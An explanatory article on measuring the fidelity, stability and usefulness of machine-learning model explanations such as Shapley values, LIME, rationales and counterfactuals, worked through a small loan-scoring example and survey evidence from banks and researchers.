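# Monitoring the quality of model explanations: low-fidelity and degenerate explanations and how to detect them

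## What a model explanation is and what it is used for

A model explanation is a statement, in numbers or words, of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Banks use such models to score loan applications, insurers to assess risk, and websites to filter abusive posts. Many are neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which make thousands or millions of small calculations that nobody can follow by reading them. A separate method or program, called the explainer, condenses these calculations into something short enough to read. Because the explainer is separate from the model, it can fail while the model works normally.

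Some models need no explainer because people can read them directly. If a lender scores applicants with a short table of points, for example, the table is the explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but note that there is no known way to build large language models like that. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that the claim "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to weigh the words of its input, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading.

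### The forms an explanation takes

Take a lender whose model looks at three yes/no features of an applicant: high debt (D), a late payment (L) and a short credit history (H). Each counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes a denial score:

s = 2D + 3(L and H)

The term "L and H" equals 1 only when the applicant has both features. The lender denies the loan when s is above 2.5. One applicant has all three features, so s = 5 and the lender denies the loan.

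An attribution gives each feature a number for its influence on the output. This requires deciding what the absence of a feature looks like, so the explainer "removes" a feature by replacing its value with the one in a reference input. Here the reference input is an applicant with none of the three features, whose score is 0. The attribution has 5 points to divide among the features. D's share is easy to assign because D always adds 2. The shares of L and H are harder to assign because either one alone adds nothing, but the two together add 3.

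The most common way to measure each feature's contribution to a prediction comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) describes how to apply this rule to a model by treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. A feature's Shapley value is the average effect of adding it on the prediction, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. With three features there are six orders.

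| Order of adding | D adds | L adds | H adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, H | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| D, H, L | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| L, D, H | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| L, H, D | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| H, D, L | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| H, L, D | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Whichever of L and H arrives last collects the whole 3 points, and each arrives last in half of the orders. For n features the general formula is

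φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For L, the sets that contain H have weights 1/6 and 2/6, and in both L adds 3, which gives 1.5 again.

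The three values sum to 5, the full gap between the applicant and the reference input. Shapley values are also the only attributions that satisfy a certain short list of axioms, which is much of their appeal. The computation grows quickly, from 8 combinations for three features to more than a billion for thirty, so the software in use approximates the values. The best-known version is SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations.

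*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains a model's prediction for one input by fitting a simpler model that imitates the original only near that input. LIME makes altered copies of the input and uses the original model to score each one. It then fits a sparse linear model, a weighted sum of a few features, to those scores and gives the weights as the explanation.

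The explanation depends on what counts as "near". In the loan example, a linear formula fitted to all eight possible applicants, counted equally, has weights of 2 for D and 1.5 each for L and H, the same as the Shapley values. If the formula is fitted to the same model using only our applicant and the three neighbours who differ in a single feature, the weights are 2, 3 and 3. LIME also draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that this sampling makes the explanation uncertain. Other methods also depend on such choices. Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring and explainability of models in production*, point out that most of the common methods rest on assumptions about background values for the features or about the model's local behaviour.

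A rationale is the part of the input selected as the reason for the output. Rationales suit text best. If the applicant had written a letter, an explainer might highlight only the sentence about the missed payment. In practice, rationales differ little from attributions, since an attribution over words becomes a rationale when only the few highest-scoring words are shown.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the decision. In the notation of Bhatt and colleagues, where f is the model, x is the input and d is a measure of distance, the explainer looks for the input c that minimises d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x). Our applicant has two equally close counterfactuals. Either removing the late payment or lengthening the history would lower the score to 2, and the lender would approve. Clearing only the debt would leave the score at 3, and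 the lender would still refuse, even though debt has the largest Shapley value. Both explanations are correct, because the attribution divides up the score and the counterfactual concerns the threshold. But an applicant who took the attribution as advice would pay off the debt and be refused again.

Language models have added another form of explanation, called stated reasons, which is the text a model gives as the reasoning behind its answer. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats highlights, natural-language explanations and step-by-step "chain of thought" as three types to evaluate separately, and warns that fluent, persuasive text can fail to capture the computations that influenced the output. Researchers also write, or have another model write, short descriptions of a language model's internal features, which are patterns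 of activity inside the network that seem to represent a concept.

### Who uses explanations, and for what

In deployed systems the main uses are these:

- An engineer looks for a fault in the model.
- A reviewer, such as a loan officer or a content moderator, checks a decision before acting on it.
- An auditor judges whether the model is sound enough to run.
- An applicant, or someone acting for them, contests a decision.

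The earliest systematic evidence on how much each of these happens is an interview study by Bhatt and colleagues, which is about seven years old. They spoke to roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists who had no explainers yet and described what they wanted from them. The other thirty or so came from organisations that had experience with the methods. Attributions were the most popular form of explanation, and Shapley values were the most popular attributions. The readers were overwhelmingly the engineers who had built the model.

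Engineers have found faults this way. One company trained a network to detect raised cheeks in video of drivers, and its explainer showed the network relying on the mouth. Cheeks rise when people smile, and the network had learned to use the smile as a cue. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) gives a standard example, a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 92.4% accuracy on test data. LIME's output shows that the score depends on a quirk of the dataset and that the classifier could not tell the two kinds of document apart outside it, which the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

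Review was less consistent. A vendor that served lenders had risk analysts check the Shapley values before launch to confirm that the model used the features a human would use. Loan officers could also see the values once the model was live. But in the sequence Bhatt and colleagues describe, the vendor generated the explanation after the officer had vetted the output and decided whether to override it, so the explanation was closer to a record of the decision than a check on it.

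Applicants received the least explanation. The lenders' customer-support teams could give them percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Our applicant would hear 40% for debt and 30% each for the late payment and the short history. But the vendor did not yet show explanations to applicants directly, and few organisations did. Organisations worried about explanations that reflected spurious correlations, about privacy and about computing time. An insurer had hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but could not use the method because it kept returning the same outliers. Explainability "simply became a checkbox" at some firms, where executives asked for it to meet AI principles.

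Later surveys suggest that the practice has spread but changed little. Decker, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, conducted 36 interviews, mainly around manufacturing, and again found that methods centre on data scientists and on evaluating the model. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that 81% of the firms using AI used some explainability method, most often feature importance (72%) and Shapley values (64%). In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 61.8% of 34 users of explanation methods named machine-learning researchers and practitioners as an intended audience, 50% named experts in other fields and 29.4% named non-experts. Only 8.8% had regulatory compliance as a goal. Seven in ten of those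 respondents worked in universities, so these figures are weak evidence about practice in banks or hospitals.

Two changes stand out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical studies, reports that practitioners increasingly adapt SHAP and LIME output to highlight what matters to their audience. This probably makes the explanations easier to use, but it adds a step at which they can become less faithful to the model. The other change is the spread of language models. The Bank and the FCA published a new survey in October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems. In 2024, foundation models, the nearest category, made up 17% of use cases. Most of the AI agents that firms had deployed recommended actions and left the decision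 to a person. The comparison with 2024 is rough because, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions, both the respondents and the questions changed. Still, a reviewer in a bank is now much more likely than before to see a language model's stated reasons.

### Fidelity, plausibility, stability and usefulness

People who call an explanation good may mean any of four things. Fidelity, which much of the literature calls "faithfulness", is how accurately the explanation represents the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Stability is how little it changes across similar inputs, repeated runs or time periods. Usefulness is whether it helps someone with their task. People confuse these properties because they often occur together, but an explanation can have any one of them without the other three.

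An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be useless. A printout of every intermediate value that a large credit network computes for one applicant is exact, but it persuades nobody and a loan officer can do nothing with it. If the network is unstable, half the values change when the applicant's income changes by a pound. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA's report on good and bad practice lists a milder version of this problem among its concerns, namely technical explanations that consumers cannot understand.

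Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on human-written explanations, which can produce plausible explanations with no guarantee of fidelity. If its explanations also change from run to run and read equally well for right and wrong decisions, a reviewer gains nothing from reading them.

An explainer that attributed every denial to the length of the applicant's surname would be perfectly stable and have no other merit.

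Strangely, an explanation can be useful without being faithful or plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg come close to this case with an invented system that highlights words in a text. When the model's output is correct, the system highlights random content words; when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though every highlight is false as an account of what the model did. The content words still make the explanations somewhat plausible. If the system instead highlighted random punctuation in the top half of the page for correct outputs and in the bottom half for wrong ones, the explanations would no longer be plausible, but a user who had spotted the pattern would still benefit.

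Given this example, survey reports that explanations helped are evidence of usefulness but do not establish fidelity. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% of respondents said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately, while 23.5% had either not evaluated fidelity or assumed it, and 44.1% named not knowing how to check explanation quality as a challenge. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), an interview study, reports the same difficulty among practitioners who work with text.

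Expert review cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful either, although it was the most common check in the survey, at 44.1%. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge fidelity by looking, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An expert can judge plausibility, which is whether the reasons resemble good reasons. The vendor in the interview study had found that LIME's explanations did not align with human intuition. LIME could have failed, or it could have accurately described an odd model, and the vendor could not tell which from intuition alone. An expert's surprise is still useful because it shows that something in the model or the explainer needs investigating. This is how the engineers noticed the mouth in the cheek detector.

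Confusing plausibility with faithfulness becomes dangerous when a decision has legal weight. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would discard an obviously bad one.

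Stability is better evidence of fidelity, but only under the assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that on similar inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, and two near-identical applicants get the same result but very different explanations, at least one of the explanations must be wrong. Stable explanations can still be unfaithful, however, as the surname explainer's are, even though they never change. The assumption can also fail. A model may refuse two similar applicants for different reasons, and faithful explanations should then differ.

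An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want a graded measure that would let people say when a method is faithful enough for a purpose. In the loan example, a different model, s = 2D + 1.5L + 1.5H, would give our applicant the same score and exactly the same Shapley values. Under that model, removing the late payment leaves a score of 3.5 and a refusal, whereas under the real one it brings approval. The difference may be tolerable for an auditor who wants to know which features count and roughly how much, but not for the applicant. For monitoring, a low-fidelity explanation is therefore one that misstates the model's behaviour by more than is acceptable for its use.

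### A record or a check

The same three numbers, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, can be stored in an audit file or shown to a loan officer who overrides the model when the reasons look wrong. A mistake in the audit file is a record-keeping error that someone can correct later, but a mistake shown to the loan officer can lead them to let a bad refusal stand.

Such mistakes can arise long after launch. Klaise and colleagues write that in production the model and the explainer usually run as two separate deployments, and the explainer sends the model many altered versions of the input. An operator can point the explainer at a duplicate of the model to keep this traffic away from live decisions. If the lender then updates the model but forgets the duplicate, the officer reads an accurate explanation of a model that no longer makes the decisions. The problem doesn't show up in the live model's accuracy figures,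 and the explanations look as sensible as before. Whether the lender needs to watch for this depends on whether the explanation is a record kept on file or a check that someone relies on and that can stop working.

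## How the fidelity of an explanation is measured

An explanation of one decision implies something about how the model would score other inputs. For example, if debt was the reason for a refusal, the denial score should fall when the debt is removed. Most fidelity measures test such implications by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the new score with the score the explanation implies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) puts eight of these measures into one notation and finds that they are based on different interpretations of what an explanation claims. Naming debt as a reason could mean that the score depends on debt, that debt alone would support the score, or that the score would fall by a stated amount without the debt.

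The loan model is small enough that we can test all of these claims by hand. Its score is s = 2D + 3(L and H), where D is high debt, L is a late payment and H is a short history. Our applicant has all three and scores 5. The table lists every way of removing features, where removing a feature means setting it to 0. The fourth column gives the sum of the removed features' Shapley values, which are 2 for D and 1.5 each for L and H.

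| Features removed | Score left | Actual drop | Drop implied by the Shapley values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| L | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| H | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| D, L | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| D, H | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| L, H | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D, L, H | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

### Removing or keeping the named features

The simplest tests suit rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define two of them for a rationale R:

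comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

In their work, f is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted. Here, f is the denial score. High comprehensiveness means that the model relied on the rationale, and a negative value means that the model became more confident when the rationale was removed. Sufficiency is how much the score drops when only the rationale is kept. A low value is better, so "sufficiency loss" is a clearer name.

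If the explanation names D as the only reason, removing D leaves a score of 3, so comprehensiveness is 2. Keeping only D gives a score of 2, so the sufficiency loss is 3. If the explanation names only L instead, comprehensiveness is 3 and the sufficiency loss is 5, because L adds nothing without H. L is therefore the better single reason by comprehensiveness but the worse one by sufficiency loss, and such conflicts are common. Naming L and H together leaves comprehensiveness at 3 but reduces the sufficiency loss to 2.

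An attribution has to become a rationale before these tests apply, usually by keeping the k features with the highest values. The choice of k affects the result, so DeYoung and colleagues also average over several sizes. They take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as rationales R₁ to R₅, add an empty rationale R₀, and compute

AOPC = (1/6) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x without Rₖ)]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". Two related measures change features slightly instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the model's score when the top-ranked features are changed, and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average for all the other features. A faithful explanation should have a large PGI and a small PGU.

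### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution also ranks the features, and a ranking can be tested without choosing a cut-off. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two curves for image classifiers. The deletion test removes pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and plots the score against the fraction removed. If the ranking is good, the score collapses early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. With n features and scores f₀, f₁, …, fₙ along the way, the area is

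AUC = (1/n) Σₖ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2

The Shapley values rank D first, with L and H tied. Removing D, L and H in that order lowers the score from 5 to 3, then 0, then 0, which gives a deletion area of 1.83. Inserting them in the same order raises the score from 0 to 2, then 2, then 5, which gives an insertion area of 2.17.

No insertion order does better than that, but removing L first and D second would give a deletion area of only 1.5. Exact Shapley values can therefore give a suboptimal order, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) shows. This happens because the features interact. For a logistic regression, or any other increasing function of a sum of separate effects, the Shapley order is always the best. The paper also adapts the tests to models whose scores don't end near zero, by measuring the area between the curve and a straight line joining its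 ends. In the loan example, the area under that line is 2.5.

Fidelity scores depend heavily on the values that replace a removed feature. Petsiuk and colleagues fill deleted regions with a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct what a small blur hides. For insertion, they start from a blurred picture because an oval patch on a plain background can look like a balloon. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real input, whereas insertion starts from an artificial image far from it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods on both tests is highly sensitive to the replacement values. Tabular data have the same problem. If the lender's reference applicant had a late payment, "removing" L would change nothing, and its comprehensiveness would drop from 3 to 0.

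### Comparing the numbers with the model's behaviour

Rankings ignore the size of the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, treats the attribution φ as a numerical forecast:

infidelity = E[ (I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the tester chooses. I·φ is the drop in the score that the attribution predicts for this change, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference, so lower is better. In the loan example, every change replaces 1s with 0s, and I·φ is the sum of the attributions of the removed features. The squared errors in the table add up to 9 over seven subsets, so the infidelity of the Shapley values is 9/7, or about 1.29.

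All of that error comes from subsets that contain only one of L and H. Three numbers cannot describe an interaction exactly, so no attribution has zero infidelity here. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.80, for values of 2.375, 1.875 and 1.875, but these add up to 6.125 instead of 5. Among attributions that add up to 5, the Shapley values have the lowest infidelity.

Yeh and colleagues prove that Shapley values minimise infidelity under one particular weighting of the subsets, and that several other well-known methods are optimal under other distributions of the perturbation I. The choice of distribution therefore partly determines which method scores best, so an infidelity figure means little without the distribution used to compute it.

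They also tested whether explanations with lower infidelity are more useful to people. They trained classifiers on pictures with captions so that one relied only on the picture and another only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and had to say whether the model used the picture or the caption. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that had an infidelity of 0.00, and 47% to 53% of the time, about chance, with the other three, whose infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55. This is encouraging, but the test favoured the measure, because the best explanation minimised infidelity for changes that covered exactly the half with the picture or the caption.

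Faithfulness correlation asks for less. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size k, draw random subsets S of that size and compute

corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S, f(x) − f(x with S removed) )

A correlation near 1 means that subsets with larger attributions produce larger drops. The scale of the attributions doesn't affect it, so doubling all three Shapley values leaves the correlation unchanged but raises infidelity from 1.29 to 6.57.

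In the loan example, the correlation depends heavily on the size of the subsets. For single features, the Shapley values are 2, 1.5 and 1.5 and the drops are 2, 3 and 3, so the correlation is −1. For pairs it is +1. Three subsets are too few, but larger samples can also mislead. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which scores features inside a language model, reports that with 20 features the confidence interval for a rank correlation covers most of the range from −1 to 1. The study therefore uses all 116 features for its main result.

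### Why a score needs a control

The deletion area of 1.83 is no better than the average for a random order, although it is well below the 2.5 under the straight line. Of the six possible orders of the three features, two give 1.83, two give 1.5 and two give 2.17, so the average is also 1.83. Hama and colleagues show that a random order matches the straight line on average when features do not interact. Here the features do interact, and comparison with the line makes every ranking look better than it is.

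Infidelity can also make a poor explanation look good. Suppose an explainer used only the two end scores, 5 and 0, and gave each feature an equal share of 1.67. Its infidelity would be 1.33, only slightly worse than the 1.29 of the Shapley values.

The remedy is to run the same test on randomly chosen features and report the ratio of the two results. In the loan example, a single random feature has an average comprehensiveness of 2.67. The ratio is 1.13 for L and 0.75 for D, so by this test naming D is worse than naming a feature at random. For sufficiency loss, where lower is better, the random average is 4.33 and the ratios are 1.15 for L and 0.69 for D.

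DeYoung and colleagues report such a control, using random scores averaged over ten runs. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, attention weights have a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random scores have 0.034, a ratio of 1.1. The attention weights are therefore barely better than random scores at identifying which words mattered. LIME scores 0.212, a ratio of 6.2. On movie reviews, LIME has a similar comprehensiveness of 0.187, but the ratio is only 3.2 because random scores have 0.058.

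The random set must remove as much information as the explanation does. A first step is to give both the same number of features. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) also corrects for the information each method is expected to remove, because the usual scores can penalise a method for how it spreads its attributions.

The ratio is unreliable when the random result is close to zero, as it is for two of the seven ERASER datasets, so the difference is better in those cases. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses a score that is already a difference, the area for removing the least important words first minus the area for removing the most important first. Two random orders should score near zero.

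### Errors the explainer can report itself

Some faults show up in the explainer's own working, without any new test of the model. LIME and similar methods fit a simple formula g to the model's scores on altered inputs z. R-squared is the share of the variation in those scores that the formula reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ w(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² / Σ w(z)[f(z) − f̄]²

Here w(z) is the weight the explainer gives z based on its closeness to the original input, and f̄ is the weighted average score. A value of 1 means a perfect fit.

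The best linear formula for all eight possible applicants, weighted equally, is g = −0.75 + 2D + 1.5L + 1.5H. Its R-squared is fairly high, at 0.79, but its prediction is off by 0.75 for every applicant. For ours, it predicts 4.25 where the model gives 5. With the denial threshold at 2.5, the formula gets three of the eight decisions wrong. These are the three applicants who differ from ours in a single feature, so the formula gives the wrong decision for every one-feature change our applicant might seek advice about.

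R-squared can also be high because the formula was fitted to too few points. A linear formula fitted only to our applicant and these three neighbours has an R-squared of 1, because four adjustable numbers can match four points exactly. But it gives an applicant with none of the features a score of −3, when the real score is 0. R-squared is more informative when it is calculated on altered inputs that the explainer did not use for the fit.

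For attributions that should add up to the change in the score, the corresponding check is the additivity error:

additivity error = | Σ φᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′)) |

where x′ is the reference input. The Shapley values add up to 5, so their error is 0. The weights of the four-point formula, 2, 3 and 3, add up to 8, for an error of 3. However, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, methods that satisfy this condition by design pass trivially. An explainer that gave all 5 points to D would pass too.

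The check can still catch an explainer that queries an outdated copy of the model. The explainer's attributions add up to the old model's score change, so their sum will not match the live model's scores if the update changed them.

Estimated Shapley values also have a sampling error. A common approach draws m random orders of adding the features and averages each feature's contribution. If the contributions of feature i have standard deviation σᵢ, its standard error is

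SE(φᵢ) = σᵢ / √m

In the loan example, D always adds 2, so its estimate is exact. L adds either 0 or 3 with equal probability, so σ is 1.5. With 100 orders the standard error is 0.15, and reducing the 95% margin to 0.1 takes about 865 orders. With ten orders, roughly one explanation in three would rank L or H above D by chance. The additivity error would not reveal these ranking errors, because the contributions in every order add up to exactly 5.

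### Stability under small changes

Testers usually measure stability alongside fidelity. Yeh and colleagues define maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the explanation among all inputs y within a distance r of x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Average sensitivity uses the mean change in the explanation instead of the maximum, and the local Lipschitz estimate divides each change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input. In practice, testers draw a few neighbouring inputs at random and generate an explanation for each.

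Our applicant has three neighbours, each differing in one feature. Removing the short history changes the Shapley values from (2, 1.5, 1.5) to (2, 0, 0), a distance of 2.12. Removing the late payment has the same effect, and removing the debt gives a distance of 2. Maximum sensitivity is therefore 2.12. The values are exact for every applicant, so they change because the model treats these people differently, not because the explainer is faulty.

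Bhatt, Weller and Moura reduce this problem by comparing only neighbours with the same prediction. If "the same prediction" means the same decision, only the applicant without debt remains, and the value is 2.

Yeh and colleagues suggest lowering sensitivity only as far as infidelity also falls. Zero sensitivity is not the target either, since the surname explainer would reach it. On images of handwritten digits, much of the instability in a gradient-based explanation was noise, and averaging the explanation over noisy copies of the input cut its sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

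### A comparison on tabular data

Researchers developed many of these measures on images, and it is unclear how well they work on the tables of customer data that banks and insurers use. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) reports a comparison on 32 classification datasets, with a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) trained on each.

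They then explained individual predictions with three methods: LIME; Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any type of model; and feature ablation, which scores each feature by the change in output when that feature alone is set to its mean. Where possible, they used five cases per class that all three models predicted correctly and five that all three got wrong.

The table gives the range of mean results across ten bands of model accuracy and both groups of cases. "Faithfulness estimate" measures whether attributions match the changes in output when features change. "Selectivity" is a form of the deletion test. "Complexity" measures how widely an attribution spreads over the features and is not a fidelity measure.

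| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Selectivity | lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |
| Complexity | lower | 2.43 to 4.97 | 2.57 to 5.22 | 1.48 to 3.18 |

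Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation wins easily on fidelity because the explainer and the metric use the same logic. The loan example supports this. Feature ablation would give our applicant's features scores of 2, 3 and 3, which are exactly the drops from removing one feature at a time, so its correlation with those drops is 1 by construction. The exact Shapley values have a correlation of −1 with the same drops.

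Selectivity avoids this circularity, but the three methods score about the same on it. The comparison has no random ordering as a control, so it is hard to say whether the methods are equally good or equally uninformative.

LIME had the best worst-case stability but was the least faithful method. Kernel SHAP's poor stability may be partly due to sampling error, since both methods used 200 altered inputs for each explanation, while the datasets had 93 features on average and one had 1,776.

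Small differences in the sensitivity figures may also be unreliable. In one band, LIME's mean maximum sensitivity (0.172) is lower than its mean average sensitivity (0.181), which is impossible if both were computed from the same perturbations.

The most useful result for a lender is probably that explanation quality did not follow the model's accuracy, so an accurate model's explanations may still be unfaithful. Explanations of wrong predictions were also often about as stable as explanations of right ones.

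### What can run on every decision

These measures all require the model's score, but not access to its internals. If an outside supplier returned only "approve" or "deny", we would see no change after removing D from our applicant, so D would seem irrelevant.

None of the measures requires ground truth, such as whether the applicant would have repaid or what the correct explanation is. Researchers do need ground truth to test the measures themselves, as in the caption experiment. Rationales marked by people can't replace it, because agreement with them shows that an explanation is plausible to people, not that it is faithful to the model.

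The real constraint is the number of extra model calls.

| Signal | Extra model calls per explanation | Where it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Additivity error | None, if the reference score is on file | Every decision |
| Shapley sampling error | None, if the explainer keeps each order's contributions | Every decision |
| R-squared of the surrogate | None on the inputs already scored; one for each fresh input | Every decision |
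| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Two, plus two for each random control set | Every decision if the model is cheap to run |
| Deletion and insertion curves | About two per feature, and as many again for each random order | A sample |
| Infidelity and faithfulness correlation | One per subset drawn, often about 100 | A sample |
| Maximum sensitivity | A complete new explanation for each neighbour | A sample |

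The number of model calls grows quickly at typical settings. *VARSHAP* (2025) uses 100 random subsets for faithfulness correlation and 10 neighbours for maximum sensitivity. If each explanation takes 200 model calls, as in the tabular comparison, explaining 10 neighbours takes 2,000 calls. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) measures fidelity on 1,000 images but robustness on only 100 of them, because of the computation required.

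Remove and retrain (ROAR) takes the most compute of these tests. It removes features from the training data in order of importance, retrains the model and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because it requires the training data and many training runs, it is best run before launch.

For a lender that makes 10,000 decisions a day, measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency without a control would add 20,000 model calls a day. Measuring maximum sensitivity, at 2,000 calls per decision, would add 20 million, or 200,000 on a 1% sample. The sample would show how stable the explainer is in general, but the explanations the loan officer reads for the other 99% of applicants would have passed only the comprehensiveness and sufficiency checks.

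## Why fidelity tests disagree and how to choose one

If the lender can give our applicant only one reason for the refusal, the best choice depends on the test. The debt (D) scores higher on sufficiency, and the late payment (L) scores higher on comprehensiveness. The applicant mostly wants to know what would change the decision, and clearing the debt would not change it.

The model is one line of arithmetic, and we can check all eight possible applicants by hand, so none of this is measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are normal, because fidelity is a shared but incomplete requirement and each test fills in the missing details differently. Other researchers blame the tests, which can be noisy or give the model inputs unlike its training data. Each diagnosis is right about some disagreements, and the two call for different remedies.

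### What a test has to fix

Shanklin and colleagues break every test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Comprehensiveness, for example, uses a single comparison and rewards a large drop in the model's output, while infidelity uses many comparisons, penalises wrong forecasts of how the output changes, and averages the results.

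They rewrote eight existing tests in this form and checked that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The tests fall into three families.

| Family | What a faithful explanation must get right | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attributions predict or track the changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | The score moves when the named features change | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
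| Retained support and invariance | The score stays high with only the named features, or stays put when the others change | Sufficiency, insertion curve, PGU |

A small example shows that the families of fidelity tests can contradict one another. A model has four yes/no features and gives a score of 20 when all four are "yes". There are three candidate attributions for that score. The infidelity test here changes one feature at a time, and the other two tests use only the two features with the highest attributions.

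| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution wins one test. The model isn't a strange one either, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of disagreements like this: people might hold rival ideas of what fidelity is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or agree on the details but measure them with different errors. They defend the second. An explanation is accurate or inaccurate only relative to a definite claim, and an attribution such as 2, 1.5, 1.5 doesn't specify one. A reader can take it as a forecast of score changes, a ranking, or a shortlist. The demand for fidelity is incomplete until someone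 specifies which reading applies, and careful measurement can't substitute for that choice.

The framework covers only tests that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Someone might instead think an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through the named features, but the framework excludes any direct test of that idea. The common standard that the paper finds among its eight tests is therefore partly a result of how it selected them, which weakens its argument. The argument still supports the narrower claim that tests that compare scores can disagree even when every score is exact.

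### A bank's way of choosing reasons

Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, but *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that neither the statutes nor the regulation defines "principal reason" well. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo propose a way to choose these reasons. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

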